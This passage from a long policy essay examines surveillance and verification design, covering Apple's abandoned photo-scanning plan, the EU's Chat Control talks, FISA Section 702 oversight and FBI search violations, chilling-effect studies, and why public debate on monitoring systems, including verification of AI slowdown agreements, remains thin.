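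A second lock prevented Apple from looking at any picture until an account had about 30 matches. Each matching voucher contained one share of a key, and Apple needed 30 shares to reconstruct it. This works because some curves take 30 points to determine, just as a straight line takes two. Phones would also send some fake matches, so that Apple could not count the real ones below the threshold. Once an account passed the threshold, an employee would look at the small copies and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house.

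Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be less than one in a trillion per year. In its tests, three out of 100 million innocent photos matched the list. To be safe, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, a customer with 10,000 photos would have about a 1 percent chance of at least one false match, which would be far too high for a system with hundreds of millions of users. But for a customer with a million photos, who would expect one false match, the chance of 30 or more is about

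$$\frac{e^{-1}}{30!} \approx 10^{-33}$$

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but with real photos they may not be. Someone who takes 40 nearly identical pictures of the same scene could get 40 false matches at once. People could also cause false matches on purpose. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhones and created unrelated pictures with identical fingerprints. Apple replied that this was not the final version, and that a second, secret fingerprint check on its servers and then a human reviewer would catch such pictures.

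### The hidden list

The most damaging objection was that a government could press Apple to add pictures popular with its opponents to the list. Customers would never know, because a fingerprint of a protest photo looks just like a fingerprint of an abuse image. A company that screens DNA orders can see which of its own sequences the system flagged, but an iPhone owner would not see which photos had been flagged. Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, researchers at Princeton, had designed a similar system and warned publicly that it could easily be used for censorship and surveillance.

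Apple said it would refuse any such demand. It would use only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments, and would ship the same list to every iPhone, with a published checksum so outsiders could confirm this. Its reviewers would also notice if an account's matches showed something other than child abuse.

The two-government rule would have made it hard for one government to corrupt the list in secret, but the safeguards were weaker against a government that openly passed a law. Apple's promise to refuse was only a policy, and the company generally obeys the laws of countries where it sells phones. Under such a law, Apple's reviewers might have had to report the protest photos instead of discarding them.

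Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, saying that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. At the same time, it announced optional end-to-end encryption for most iCloud data, including photos. With end-to-end encryption, only users can read their data, not the company that stores or delivers it. In 2023 Erik Neuenschwander, who was responsible for privacy and child safety at Apple, adopted the critics' argument, writing that scanning would create new openings for data thieves and that searching for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

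Later events gave some support to both sides. In early 2025 Britain reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data. Apple refused to build a backdoor, as it had said it would, but it stopped offering the encryption to new users in Britain, which left them with less protection.

### Scanning messages in the European Union

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services to scan for child-abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. Opponents call it Chat Control. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the orders could also have covered end-to-end encrypted services. These services would have had to check messages on the phone before encrypting them, much as Apple had planned to check photos.

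The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude encrypted messages from scanning, but the member governments could not agree. In October 2025 Denmark, which was chairing their talks, gave up on compulsory scanning and proposed making voluntary scanning permanent. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes a critic who thinks the plan would still pressure companies, because it would reward or penalise them according to whether they scan.

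A temporary 2021 law already allowed voluntary scanning, but it lapsed on 3 April 2026 after Parliament and the governments failed to agree on an extension. Parliament wanted to restrict scanning to images that authorities had already identified, or to users the police had flagged, according to The Brussels Times' *End of 'Chat Control'* (2026). Most governments thought these limits would make scanning ineffective.

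The temporary rules returned in July even though more members of Parliament voted to reject the governments' text than to keep it. Rejection at that stage required 360 votes and got only 314, according to Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* (2026). Parliament secured an exemption for any content to which a service applies, has applied or will apply end-to-end encryption. The words "will apply" rule out scanning a message on the phone just before encrypting it. The rules now run until April 2028, when they will have been in force for almost seven years, apart from the gap in 2026.

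The talks on a permanent law continue. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes the main dispute as a choice between letting services choose to scan all their users and requiring them to scan suspects. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a sixth round of high-level talks ended on 29 September without agreement on private chats.

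By late November negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content from the permanent law too, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They had not agreed whether companies may look for new images and grooming as well as known images, or whether a judge must approve searches of particular people. The next round of negotiations is due on 8 December.

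The question about new images is partly technical. The Brussels Times reports that experts see no way to detect abuse images without "unacceptably high" error rates. Their objection is most convincing for new images and grooming, because software has to judge what a picture shows or what an adult intends. Matching known images is a narrower task, and Apple's tests suggest it produces far fewer errors. Parliament's version would therefore burden fewer innocent people, but it would miss children whose abuse the authorities don't yet know about.

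### Phones and catastrophic risk

Contact tracing would be useful in an engineered pandemic as well as a natural one. Governments could prepare a decentralised app in advance, whereas the English app arrived six months after the first lockdown. Such an app would help contain the outbreak but would not help find whoever had started it.

The English app could save lives with 29 percent of adults using it because it didn't have to detect every encounter, and preventing one infection also prevented later ones. Both people need the app for it to detect an encounter, so if users and non-users mixed at random, it would have covered only 0.29², or about 8 percent, of encounters between adults. A system meant to stop a lone attacker can fail by missing that one person, who could avoid phone monitoring by leaving the phone at home.

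Apple's threshold would not transfer well either. People who collect abuse images often have many, so Apple could wait for 30 matches. Someone planning a biological attack may need only one set of instructions, and a system that reacted to a single match would lose most of its protection against false alarms. Fingerprints also work only for material that someone has already identified, so they would miss a new weapon design.

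Police may want access to any system that keeps identifiable records, as they did in Singapore. The government there restricted police access only after most of the population had joined on the understanding that the data were for contact tracing. Police could also want the order records that DNA suppliers must keep under the new American policy.

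## Court and watchdog oversight of American surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which dates from 2008, lets American analysts read people's emails and messages in full. A contact tracing app like DP-3T protects privacy by giving officials almost nothing to read, but Section 702 relies mainly on rules that judges, auditors and politicians enforce. It is therefore a good test of how such checks work when the technology hides very little.

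### What the government collects

Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners it reasonably believes are outside the United States. Analysts list a target's email addresses or phone numbers, and American phone and internet companies must then hand over the target's communications. No judge approves individual targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023.

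Americans' messages enter the database when targets communicate with them. If a target in Karachi emails a cousin in Chicago, the government gets the cousin's replies too. It may not target the cousin, but analysts can later search the database for the cousin's name without a warrant. Most of the political dispute concerns these searches. ("Americans" here includes permanent residents and some companies and associations.)

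The government may collect intelligence on foreign governments, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In 2024 Congress added drug trafficking to this list. This was function creep, but it happened through legislation that voters could see.

### The layers of control

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of 11 federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. Once a year the government asks it to approve the categories of intelligence it wants to collect, along with rules for choosing targets and for keeping, sharing and searching messages. The judges check these against the law and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. They sometimes refuse approval, as in February 2025, when the court rejected the first application to collect intelligence on drugs because the rules protecting Americans were not explicit enough. It approved an amended version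 in April.

The rules on keeping and sharing messages generally require agencies to delete unreviewed messages after about five years. In their reports, agencies replace an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person" unless the reader needs to know who the person is. In 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA) revealed 24,487 identities at the request of other agencies, almost twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about attempted cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

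Every search must be designed to find foreign intelligence, and the analyst must have specific facts suggesting that it will. The FBI can search only the communications of targets relevant to its national security investigations, roughly 10,600 people or groups, which is about 3 percent of all targets. Since 2024, its staff have had to write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before running a search about an American. With narrow exceptions, they can no longer search solely for evidence of a crime.

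The Justice Department's National Security Division audits every FBI search for an American within 180 days. The department's inspector general, who investigates misconduct and waste, reviews the system less often. Congress receives reports of violations and must renew the law every few years. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an agency with up to five members, can read classified files and publish recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to follow them.

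### Whom the FBI searched for

The Justice Department's auditors noticed a sharp rise in improper FBI searches around 2016, according to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2025). They attributed many of these searches to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the rules. Some staff ran large batches of names at once, so one mistake could produce thousands of violations. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practices violated Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI changed its software and training in 2019, but the auditors still found serious violations in 2020 and 2021.

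According to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a blog post that favours a warrant requirement, a court counted more than 278,000 improper searches in an April 2022 opinion published a year later. They included searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors suspected foreign influence on the campaign, but the Justice Department found sufficient foreign ties for only eight of the search terms.

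FBI staff also ran more than 20,000 searches on people affiliated with groups suspected of involvement in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. Senior officials blamed confusion about the rules. Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican, later identified himself as a lawmaker whose name the FBI had searched for, CyberScoop reported.

These cases do not show that the FBI's leaders set out to spy on their opponents. The people affected came from both sides of politics, and the FBI's explanation, that staff were confused about the rules, is plausible for many of the searches. A search also finds only messages the government has already collected, so it would normally find nothing on someone who never communicated with a target. In 2014 the oversight board unanimously concluded that this limit would make Section 702 a relatively poor tool for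 repressing dissent. But the FBI's explanation is worrying in a different way, because it means staff searched for protesters and political donors without understanding when they were allowed to.

### How far the searches fell

ODNI first published the FBI's total number of searches for 2021, which MeriTalk gives as 3,394,053. The next year, ODNI began counting each search term once, no matter how many times the FBI used it.

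| Twelve months to November | Searches, including repeats | Different search terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | about 3.0 million |
| 2022 | about 204,000 | about 119,000 |
| 2023 | | 57,094 |
| 2024 | | 5,518 |
| 2025 | | 7,413 |

The fall from 2021 to 2022 is partly misleading because about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches were for possible victims of foreign hackers who had tried to break into American infrastructure. Without those searches, the total still fell by 86 percent, from about 1.5 million to 204,000.

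The figures count search terms, not people. One person may have ten terms, including a name, a passport number and several email addresses. If a batch of 50 terms includes one American, the FBI counts all 50. Just over half of the terms in 2025 concerned a target or subject of an FBI investigation. The FBI used 786 of the terms mainly to protect the person they concerned, for example from hackers.

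One important reform was to stop the FBI's search system from including Section 702 data by default. Staff had been able to search the data without meaning to, and now they have to select it. The FBI also made staff explain their searches, introduced penalties for repeated mistakes, and required lawyers to approve large batches of searches. Congress wrote many of these measures into law in April 2024 and added the audit of every search for an American.

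The inspector general found that the widespread violations appeared to have stopped, and that most of the rest were administrative errors such as typing mistakes. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the board's staff, puts compliance at 98.5 percent for April to November 2024. At that rate, about 110 of the 7,413 terms of 2025 would have been improper.

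Some officials told the inspector general they worried that the FBI now searches too little and might be missing threats. The board's staff cite paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of punishment as possible reasons. Missed threats would be a real drawback of strict oversight, but nobody has published a count. Meanwhile, searches the FBI classifies as sensitive, such as those concerning politicians, journalists or religious groups, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The figures don't show how many of these searches were justified.

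### Searches that nobody logged

The audits cover only what the software records as a search. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court signed an opinion that reportedly criticised a way to avoid the audits, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which draws on articles in Wired and The New York Times.

The rules allow analysts to open a foreign target's messages, and analysts could then use a filter to show only those exchanged with one American. This gave much the same result as searching for the American by name, but without the approval, written justification and record that the law requires for a search. The court found that this filtering amounted to a search and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters, but it still approved another year of collection.

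Missing records make compliance rates hard to interpret. Eight days after the ruling, the government published *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a fact sheet that claimed 98.9 percent compliance for the FBI searches the Justice Department had reviewed. If, hypothetically, staff ran 7,000 logged searches, of which 99 percent followed the rules, and another 3,000 unlogged searches through filters without approval, the true compliance rate would be about 69 percent. An auditor who checked every logged search would still report 99 percent. Inspectors under a warhead treaty would have the same problem with undeclared warheads.

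The government had 180 days to publish the opinion or a summary of its legal conclusions. It missed the 13 September deadline, and two Democratic senators accused it in late October of hiding "serious abuses" while it lobbied to renew the law. The Justice Department has appealed against the ruling. Until the opinion is public, outsiders cannot tell how often analysts used the filters to read Americans' messages, or whether they did so deliberately to avoid the rules.

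### Evidence that the programme prevents harm

The government's main published measure is how often the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. The oversight board's staff report that 63 percent of the articles in the briefing contained Section 702 information in 2025, up from 59 percent in 2024. This shows that analysts use the programme heavily, but not that it prevented anything. An article might include a detail that analysts could have learned another way.

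The board's 2014 report has better evidence. The board examined about 50 terrorism cases and found that in roughly 30 of them, Section 702 had provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots. In 2009, for example, the NSA intercepted an email to an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan from Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway. The board found no case in which a separate programme that collected Americans' phone records in bulk had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended that bulk collection in 2015. The board's praise of Section 702 is more credible because it was willing to reject the phone records programme.

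In 2023 the five members agreed that Section 702 was valuable and that Congress should renew it, but they disagreed about searches for Americans. The three Democrats saw much weaker evidence that these searches were useful and wanted the surveillance court to approve each one. The two Republicans thought this requirement would harm security too much. The 2026 staff report says the searches helped stop several threats to life and infrastructure, but the public version of its executive summary doesn't describe the cases in enough detail to settle the disagreement.

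### Chilling effects after the 2013 disclosures

Surveillance can also discourage people from reading or writing about lawful subjects, even when officials follow the rules. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Some described PRISM, which collects data from internet companies under Section 702. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Jonathon Penney examined whether people read less about terrorism after these reports.

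Penney chose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, using a list of terrorism-related keywords from the US Department of Homeland Security. He compared their monthly views from January 2012 to May 2013 with those from June 2013 to August 2014. His method, an interrupted time series, fits a trend to each period. In a simple form,

$$V_t = a + bt + cD_t + d(t-t_0)D_t$$

where *V* is the number of views in month *t*, *t*<sub>0</sub> is June 2013, and *D* is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The number *c* measures a sudden jump or fall, and *d* measures a change in the trend.

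Both changed in the direction Penney expected. According to a Reuters report on the study, views rose to about 3 million a month just before the disclosures, then fell 27 percent to 2.2 million within two months. They later went below 2 million. Penney found no similar fall in the other groups of articles he used for comparison.

The timing is suggestive, but the study has only 32 monthly data points. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably increased interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, which would make a later fall look larger. Views had also been as low as 2.2 million earlier in the period, so the initial drop only returned them to an earlier level. The data do not separate American readers from others, and some readers may have looked for the same information somewhere less exposed.

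Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches from the United States and 40 of its trading partners. Searches fell most for terms that people rated as sensitive both personally and in relation to the government, and some of the decline was in searches about health. Sixteen percent of the 520 American writers surveyed in 2013 by PEN, a writers' organisation, said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. The survey relied on self-reports, and writers who were already worried may have been more likely to answer.

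Together these studies suggest that surveillance probably has some chilling effect, but its size is uncertain. They measure how people reacted to news of surveillance, so they cannot show how much a well-supervised programme would deter people if the public understood its limits. They do show why even a high compliance rate can miss some of the harm, because when someone avoids an article on terrorism for fear of being watched, there is no violation for an auditor to find.

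### The law expires, but collection continues

The 2024 law extended Section 702 only until April 2026. President Trump wanted to extend it for another 18 months without changes, but on 17 April about 20 House Republicans joined most House Democrats to block this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026). A five-year extension with modest reforms also failed. Congress then extended Section 702 for ten days, and later for another 45.

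Many of the rebels wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching their collected data for an American's messages. Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer, argued that officials should not need separate permission to look at information they had lawfully collected, as KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports. Supporters of a warrant rule reply that the government never needed a warrant to collect the American's side of the conversation, so the search is the first chance for a judge to consider that person's rights. A federal judge in Brooklyn ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches for a US resident's messages had violated the Fourth Amendment, but she still allowed the evidence. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that agencies could still search freely for foreigners under a warrant rule.

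On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal with stricter internal controls and up to five years in prison for deliberate misuse, but no warrant requirement. Senate leaders opposed an unrelated provision in the bill that banned a government digital currency. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). On 5 June the Senate voted 52–47 against taking up the House bill. The House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198 on 11 June, and the law expired the next day.

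Collection continued after the lapse because the court's approval from March lasts a year, until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that in November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount collected. He still wanted a quick renewal in case internet companies began to refuse requests. The expiry date therefore gave Congress less immediate power than it seemed to, but reformers still have some bargaining power because a new law is needed.

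By 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill. Some senior Democrats want to finish the renewal before their party takes control of Congress in January. More than 25 civil society groups object that including it would force lawmakers to accept or reject the whole bill without a separate vote on a warrant requirement.

### Whom the overseers depend on

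Congress designed the oversight board to be independent and allows no more than three of its five members to come from the same party. But in January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats after they declined to resign. This left only the Republican Beth Williams, and the board needs three members for a quorum. Two of the Democrats sued, and a judge ruled in their favour in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the ruling.

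The 2026 report lists Williams as the only member. The full board had approved the project in December 2024, but no quorum voted on the report's findings. The staff considered only what had changed since 2023, so the board entered the renewal debate without a new judgement on whether searches for Americans should require a court's approval. Its staff can still publish awkward facts, such as the rise in sensitive searches, but the members who had pressed for a stronger check were no longer on the board.

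The FBI's internal auditors were also in a weak position. The inspector general found that their office consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the FBI told its staff that it would merge the office into another division and eliminate its head's post. The head resigned the following month.

An auditor can be useful even when it is part of the government. The Justice Department's auditors, who work under the attorney general, found many of the FBI's worst violations. They could read the search records and report to judges whom the President cannot dismiss. But they often disagreed with the FBI's lawyers about basic definitions, and poor communication substantially delayed reports of violations to the court, according to EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022).

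The judges can limit or end the programme, but they rely largely on what the government tells them. They have been reluctant to stop collection, even after finding violations in 2018 and after the ruling on filters. Auditors began noticing problems around 2016, and it took about five years and several court orders for improper searches to fall sharply. That delay might be too long for a monitoring system whose operators could arrest its critics.

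People outside the government can do little to correct this. In 2013, a few months before Snowden's disclosures, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not prove that the government had collected their messages. The government controls that evidence and the release of the surveillance court's opinions. Journalists revealed the ruling on filters while the opinion remained secret.

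## Why there may be little serious public discussion

In 2018 Garfinkel complained that debates about surveillance mostly concern programmes that already exist or are just getting started, and rarely what a good future for surveillance would be. He wanted people to discuss what forms of it they might want in 10 or 20 years, as new dangers appear. The 2026 debate over Section 702 was long and public, but it was mainly about whether to add a warrant requirement to an existing programme.

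Garfinkel called this his "fairly non-expert" view, and he didn't base it on a count of articles or speeches. Whether he was right also depends on what counts as serious discussion. At a minimum, participants should discuss a specific design, so that they are all arguing about the same thing. They should cover how often it would miss a real danger or flag someone innocent, who controls it, and who could change what it looks for. Proposals differ widely on these points.

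| Proposal | Specific design | Error rates | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaser and colleagues' warhead test | Yes | Yes, from simulations | Host and inspector, with separate steps for each |
| Apple's photo scanning | Yes | Yes, from Apple's own tests | Apple, using lists from child-safety organisations |
| Dean and Larsen's compute accounting | Yes | A rough estimate of 6 percent | The company, checked by an outside auditor |
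| Bostrom's freedom tag | In outline | None | Mostly left open |
| Trump's AI system for the Biological Weapons Convention | None published | None | Not stated |

Of these, only Apple's plan both covered all three points and reached a mass audience. Apple was about to put the system on people's phones, which gave journalists and programmers a reason to read the technical documents.

### Where the discussion is thin

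Experts on treaties between states do discuss verification seriously and in public, contrary to the hypothesis. The journal *Science & Global Security* has published technical work on arms control since 1989, and VERTIC, a research centre in London, has specialised in verification since 1986. Governments have also paid for studies, including two decades of work on detecting nuclear tests.

Much less has been published on monitoring individuals to prevent a catastrophe, though some work exists. In 1998 the writer David Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* that citizens should be able to watch the authorities in return, and Schneier published a rebuttal ten years later. Nielsen, who cites both, still calls the range of possible designs "surprisingly unexplored".

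Nielsen also met reluctance on the earlier question of whether cheap and easy recipes for catastrophe will one day exist. He expected people to have an instinctive yes or no, but a third group did not want to engage with the question at all. He thinks they are choosing the comfortable answer without arguing for it. People who won't consider the danger have little reason to discuss how to detect it. However, Nielsen doesn't say how many people he talked to or who they were.

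### The AI debate of 2026

Public attention to AI grew quickly in the second half of 2026. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*). In September the columnist Ezra Klein called in The New York Times for a ban on AI that improves itself. The economist Tyler Cowen responded two days later (reading list in Shapira, 2026, *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voter backlash in November's elections.

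Surveys find strong support for slowing AI development. In an AP-NORC poll from early October, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Wiblin, apparently citing another survey, puts the figures at 67 percent for too fast and 2 percent for too slow. He adds that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

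These questions measure whether people want restraint. Someone who wants slower AI may strongly oppose letting foreign inspectors into American data centres, or may have no opinion on it. The surveys therefore do not show whether the public would accept any particular system for checking an agreement.

When verification comes up in the debate, it is often used to dismiss a slowdown in a sentence or two. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes an interview in which Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said on Fox News in September that, unlike in the Cold War, it would be impossible to check whether China was keeping its promises on AI. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety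 Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

Whether Sacks is right depends on what is promised. With more research and enough access, it may be possible to check a promise to declare training runs that need thousands of chips for months, but it probably isn't possible to check a promise not to look for better algorithms.

Supporters of a slowdown can be just as vague. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who question staff and examine equipment, and compares hiding a training run from them to getting a plane off a runway without air traffic control noticing. The comparison may hold for a very large run in a known building. It would be more useful to know how often such inspectors would miss a run spread over several sites, or one in an undeclared building.

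Some of the coverage is better. The Indian Express explained to a general audience who would get access to AI companies, and at what stage, under American proposals and Chinese rules. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they discuss vary in maturity. But josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, asserts that almost nobody in the public reads the academic papers. The piece is an explainer for friends who support a slowdown for reasons such as job losses and don't know the research.

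That assertion is plausible but comes without data. Dickens's *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap* reviewed 77 organisations and found that policy advocacy and communication were neglected across AI safety in general. The public debate about AI is large, but most of it concerns whether to slow down and whether China would cheat. The specific designs are still mainly a subject for specialists. Counts of news stories and citations would test this better than impressions do.

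### Police states, and privacy against security

People may avoid discussing these systems because they associate surveillance with police states. Nielsen thinks ubiquitous surveillance has become anathema for good reason, and mentions the Stasi, the KGB, the Gulag and Orwell's *1984*. If this association discouraged discussion, we would expect the least discussion of systems that watch individuals and the most of systems that watch governments. That is roughly the pattern, but it could have other causes, such as governments signing treaties and paying researchers to study them.

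For now, this explanation is plausible but mostly conjecture. Researchers could test it directly by describing the same system to two groups, calling it surveillance for one and verification for the other, and comparing how willing each group is to discuss the details. They could also ask whether Germans from counties that had many Stasi informers are less willing to discuss such systems. Lichter and colleagues studied trust in those counties, but not willingness to discuss monitoring.

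Garfinkel blames the way people frame the debate. They argue about how much privacy to give up for a certain amount of security, or deny that there is any trade-off, and both distract from designs that would make the trade-off smaller. He also says that people wrongly assume that analysing data requires collecting it. His examples include a method for detecting tax fraud, published in 2015, that compares companies' records of sales and purchases and shows the tax office only the discrepancies. He believed that the Estonian government had used it.

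The dispute over Section 702 fits this description fairly well. Politicians argued mainly about warrants, a question of where to set the balance, although one of the important reforms changed the FBI's search software. The European argument over scanning messages fits less well, because negotiators spent months on technical distinctions between known images, new images and encrypted messages. There is good evidence that the frame is common, but it is harder to show that it causes the lack of discussion. People may fall back on general values because nobody has given them a design to discuss.

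### Secrecy and dangerous details

Secrecy is the explanation with the most direct evidence. The public debated the renewal of Section 702 without seeing the surveillance court's ruling on filters. In AI, Fist and colleagues write that much of the best information "remains inside company walls", and that the law requires companies to disclose very little of it. Companies used to publish more. In 2020, for example, OpenAI published details of how it had built and trained GPT-3, one of its early language models.

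Agencies argue for keeping a method secret because people could evade it if they knew how it worked, and a company that sells one to the police may want secrecy to protect its profits. Garfinkel points out that error rates can be missing even when nobody is hiding them. For example, nobody routinely records how often an individual police officer's suspicions turn out to be correct. A facial recognition system can at least be tested, so people can debate what rate of false alarms is acceptable.

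However, secrecy explains the lack of public numbers better than the lack of public designs for monitoring systems. Nuclear warhead designs are among the most closely guarded secrets, yet physicists have published detailed methods for verifying warheads. Outsiders could also publish designs for other kinds of monitoring.

Some experts also keep quiet because they fear giving someone a dangerous idea. Nielsen cites Ted Taylor, an American nuclear weapons designer, who told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. Taylor did give a few general hints about a crude bomb, and another physicist, Peter Zimmerman, worked out a design after reading them. Nielsen suspects that early warnings about AI had a similar effect, because they seem to have inspired several ambitious people to start AI companies.

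This is good evidence that fear keeps some details out of print, often rightly. But that fear applies mainly to details about the weapons. The public can discuss who may search DNA order records, and how long suppliers should keep them, without learning how to make a virus. The fear is more relevant to error rates, because a full account of what a system misses would also help an attacker. A partial solution is to publish the overall error rate and give the list of gaps only to auditors.

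### Separate experts

Designing a monitoring system takes people who understand the danger, the technology and the law, and they rarely have the same training. Nielsen argues that people's intuitions about catastrophic risk depend heavily on their field. An economist and a security expert will have different senses of what can go wrong. He gives the example of climate scientists who understood past climates very well but seemed poorly informed about carbon capture.

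Nielsen offers this as an observation and did not measure it. Several projects have crossed these boundaries. Biologists and cryptographers built SecureDNA together, and a computer scientist helped two physicists adapt zero-knowledge proofs to warheads. The *AViD Workshop 2026* took place alongside a major academic conference on computer security and covered power sensors as well as cryptography. These examples may be exceptions, which researchers could check by counting how often work on nuclear, biological and AI verification cites work from the other fields.

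### Who pays for restraint

Nielsen notes that many kinds of safety are public goods, which markets undersupply because people benefit whether or not they pay. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Launch* warns that AI may bring risks that industry has little incentive to solve. Competition makes this worse. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that a company that holds back a model loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

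Limits on a monitoring system are also hard to fund. The police or a company may pay for a system that finds more, but its limits mainly benefit the people it watches, who usually aren't the customers. Limits do get funded when the party being watched can refuse to take part, which supports this explanation. Nuclear states fund research into information barriers because they want to protect secrets about their own warheads, and DNA suppliers have a commercial reason to keep their customers' designs confidential.

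The available funding figures are too patchy to prove much. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI, a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to support 14 staff. AVERI focuses mainly on audits of AI companies, though the highest of its four proposed levels of assurance would be strong enough for a treaty. By comparison, Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that £27 million was available for about 60 projects on making AI systems behave as intended. Companies have a clearer interest in that research, because customers want AI that does what they ask.

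Some organisations may yet pay for verification. Brundage expects insurers and large corporate buyers to start demanding independent audits. The Institute for Progress wants the government's AI testing centre and industry to lead a consortium that would build and deploy verification tools. But insurers have no obvious reason to pay to protect the privacy of people who don't buy their policies.

Governments have little reason to order a verification system until they have made a promise that needs checking. China experts disagree about whether the current talks should aim for such a promise. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes one former official who wants an agreement that would constrain both countries, and an analyst who would settle for a way to manage crises. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the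 United States could slow its companies without losing its lead, and so might not need an agreement with China. If American officials agree, they will have less reason to develop ways to check on China, though they will still need to check American companies.

The case that incentives are weak is therefore fairly strong, but evidence is lacking that more money would improve public debate as well as produce more technical papers.

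### Whether discussing a design helps to legitimise it

People who distrust surveillance may also avoid discussing better designs because they think the discussion itself makes surveillance more likely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, made a related argument when Apple announced in 2021 that it would scan users' photos. It said that even a narrow, carefully planned backdoor is still a backdoor, and that Apple would be building a complete system that outside pressure would be enough to expand.

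A further argument is that sensors, software and trained staff are expensive and slow to put in place, while the limits on their use are easy to remove. Impressive limits may persuade the public to accept the system, and a later government can keep it and drop the limits. Civil-liberties experts who helped to write the limits will have lent the system their reputations. They will also find it harder to argue that the system should not exist once they are negotiating over how many matches should trigger a review. A flat refusal is much easier to defend and leaves nothing to audit.

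Singapore supports part of this, because the government disclosed police access to its contact tracing data only after most of the population had joined.

Detailed discussion helped to stop Apple's system, though, and Kulshrestha and Mayer were unusually credible critics because they had designed a similar one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also criticised Apple's design in detail, so its fear of legitimising such systems did not stop it from discussing them. Nielsen doesn't say whether this fear is why some people refuse to consider better versions, and it is conjecture that the fear explains why there is so little discussion.

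The main reply is that silence won't stop people from building a system after a disaster, and that those who build it in a hurry will be the ones who intend to run it. Nielsen observes that the designers of surveillance systems have typically put the regime's interests ahead of the public's. The American government began collecting phone records in bulk after the attacks of September 2001 and did not publicly confirm this until 2013. Congress took another two years to end the programme.

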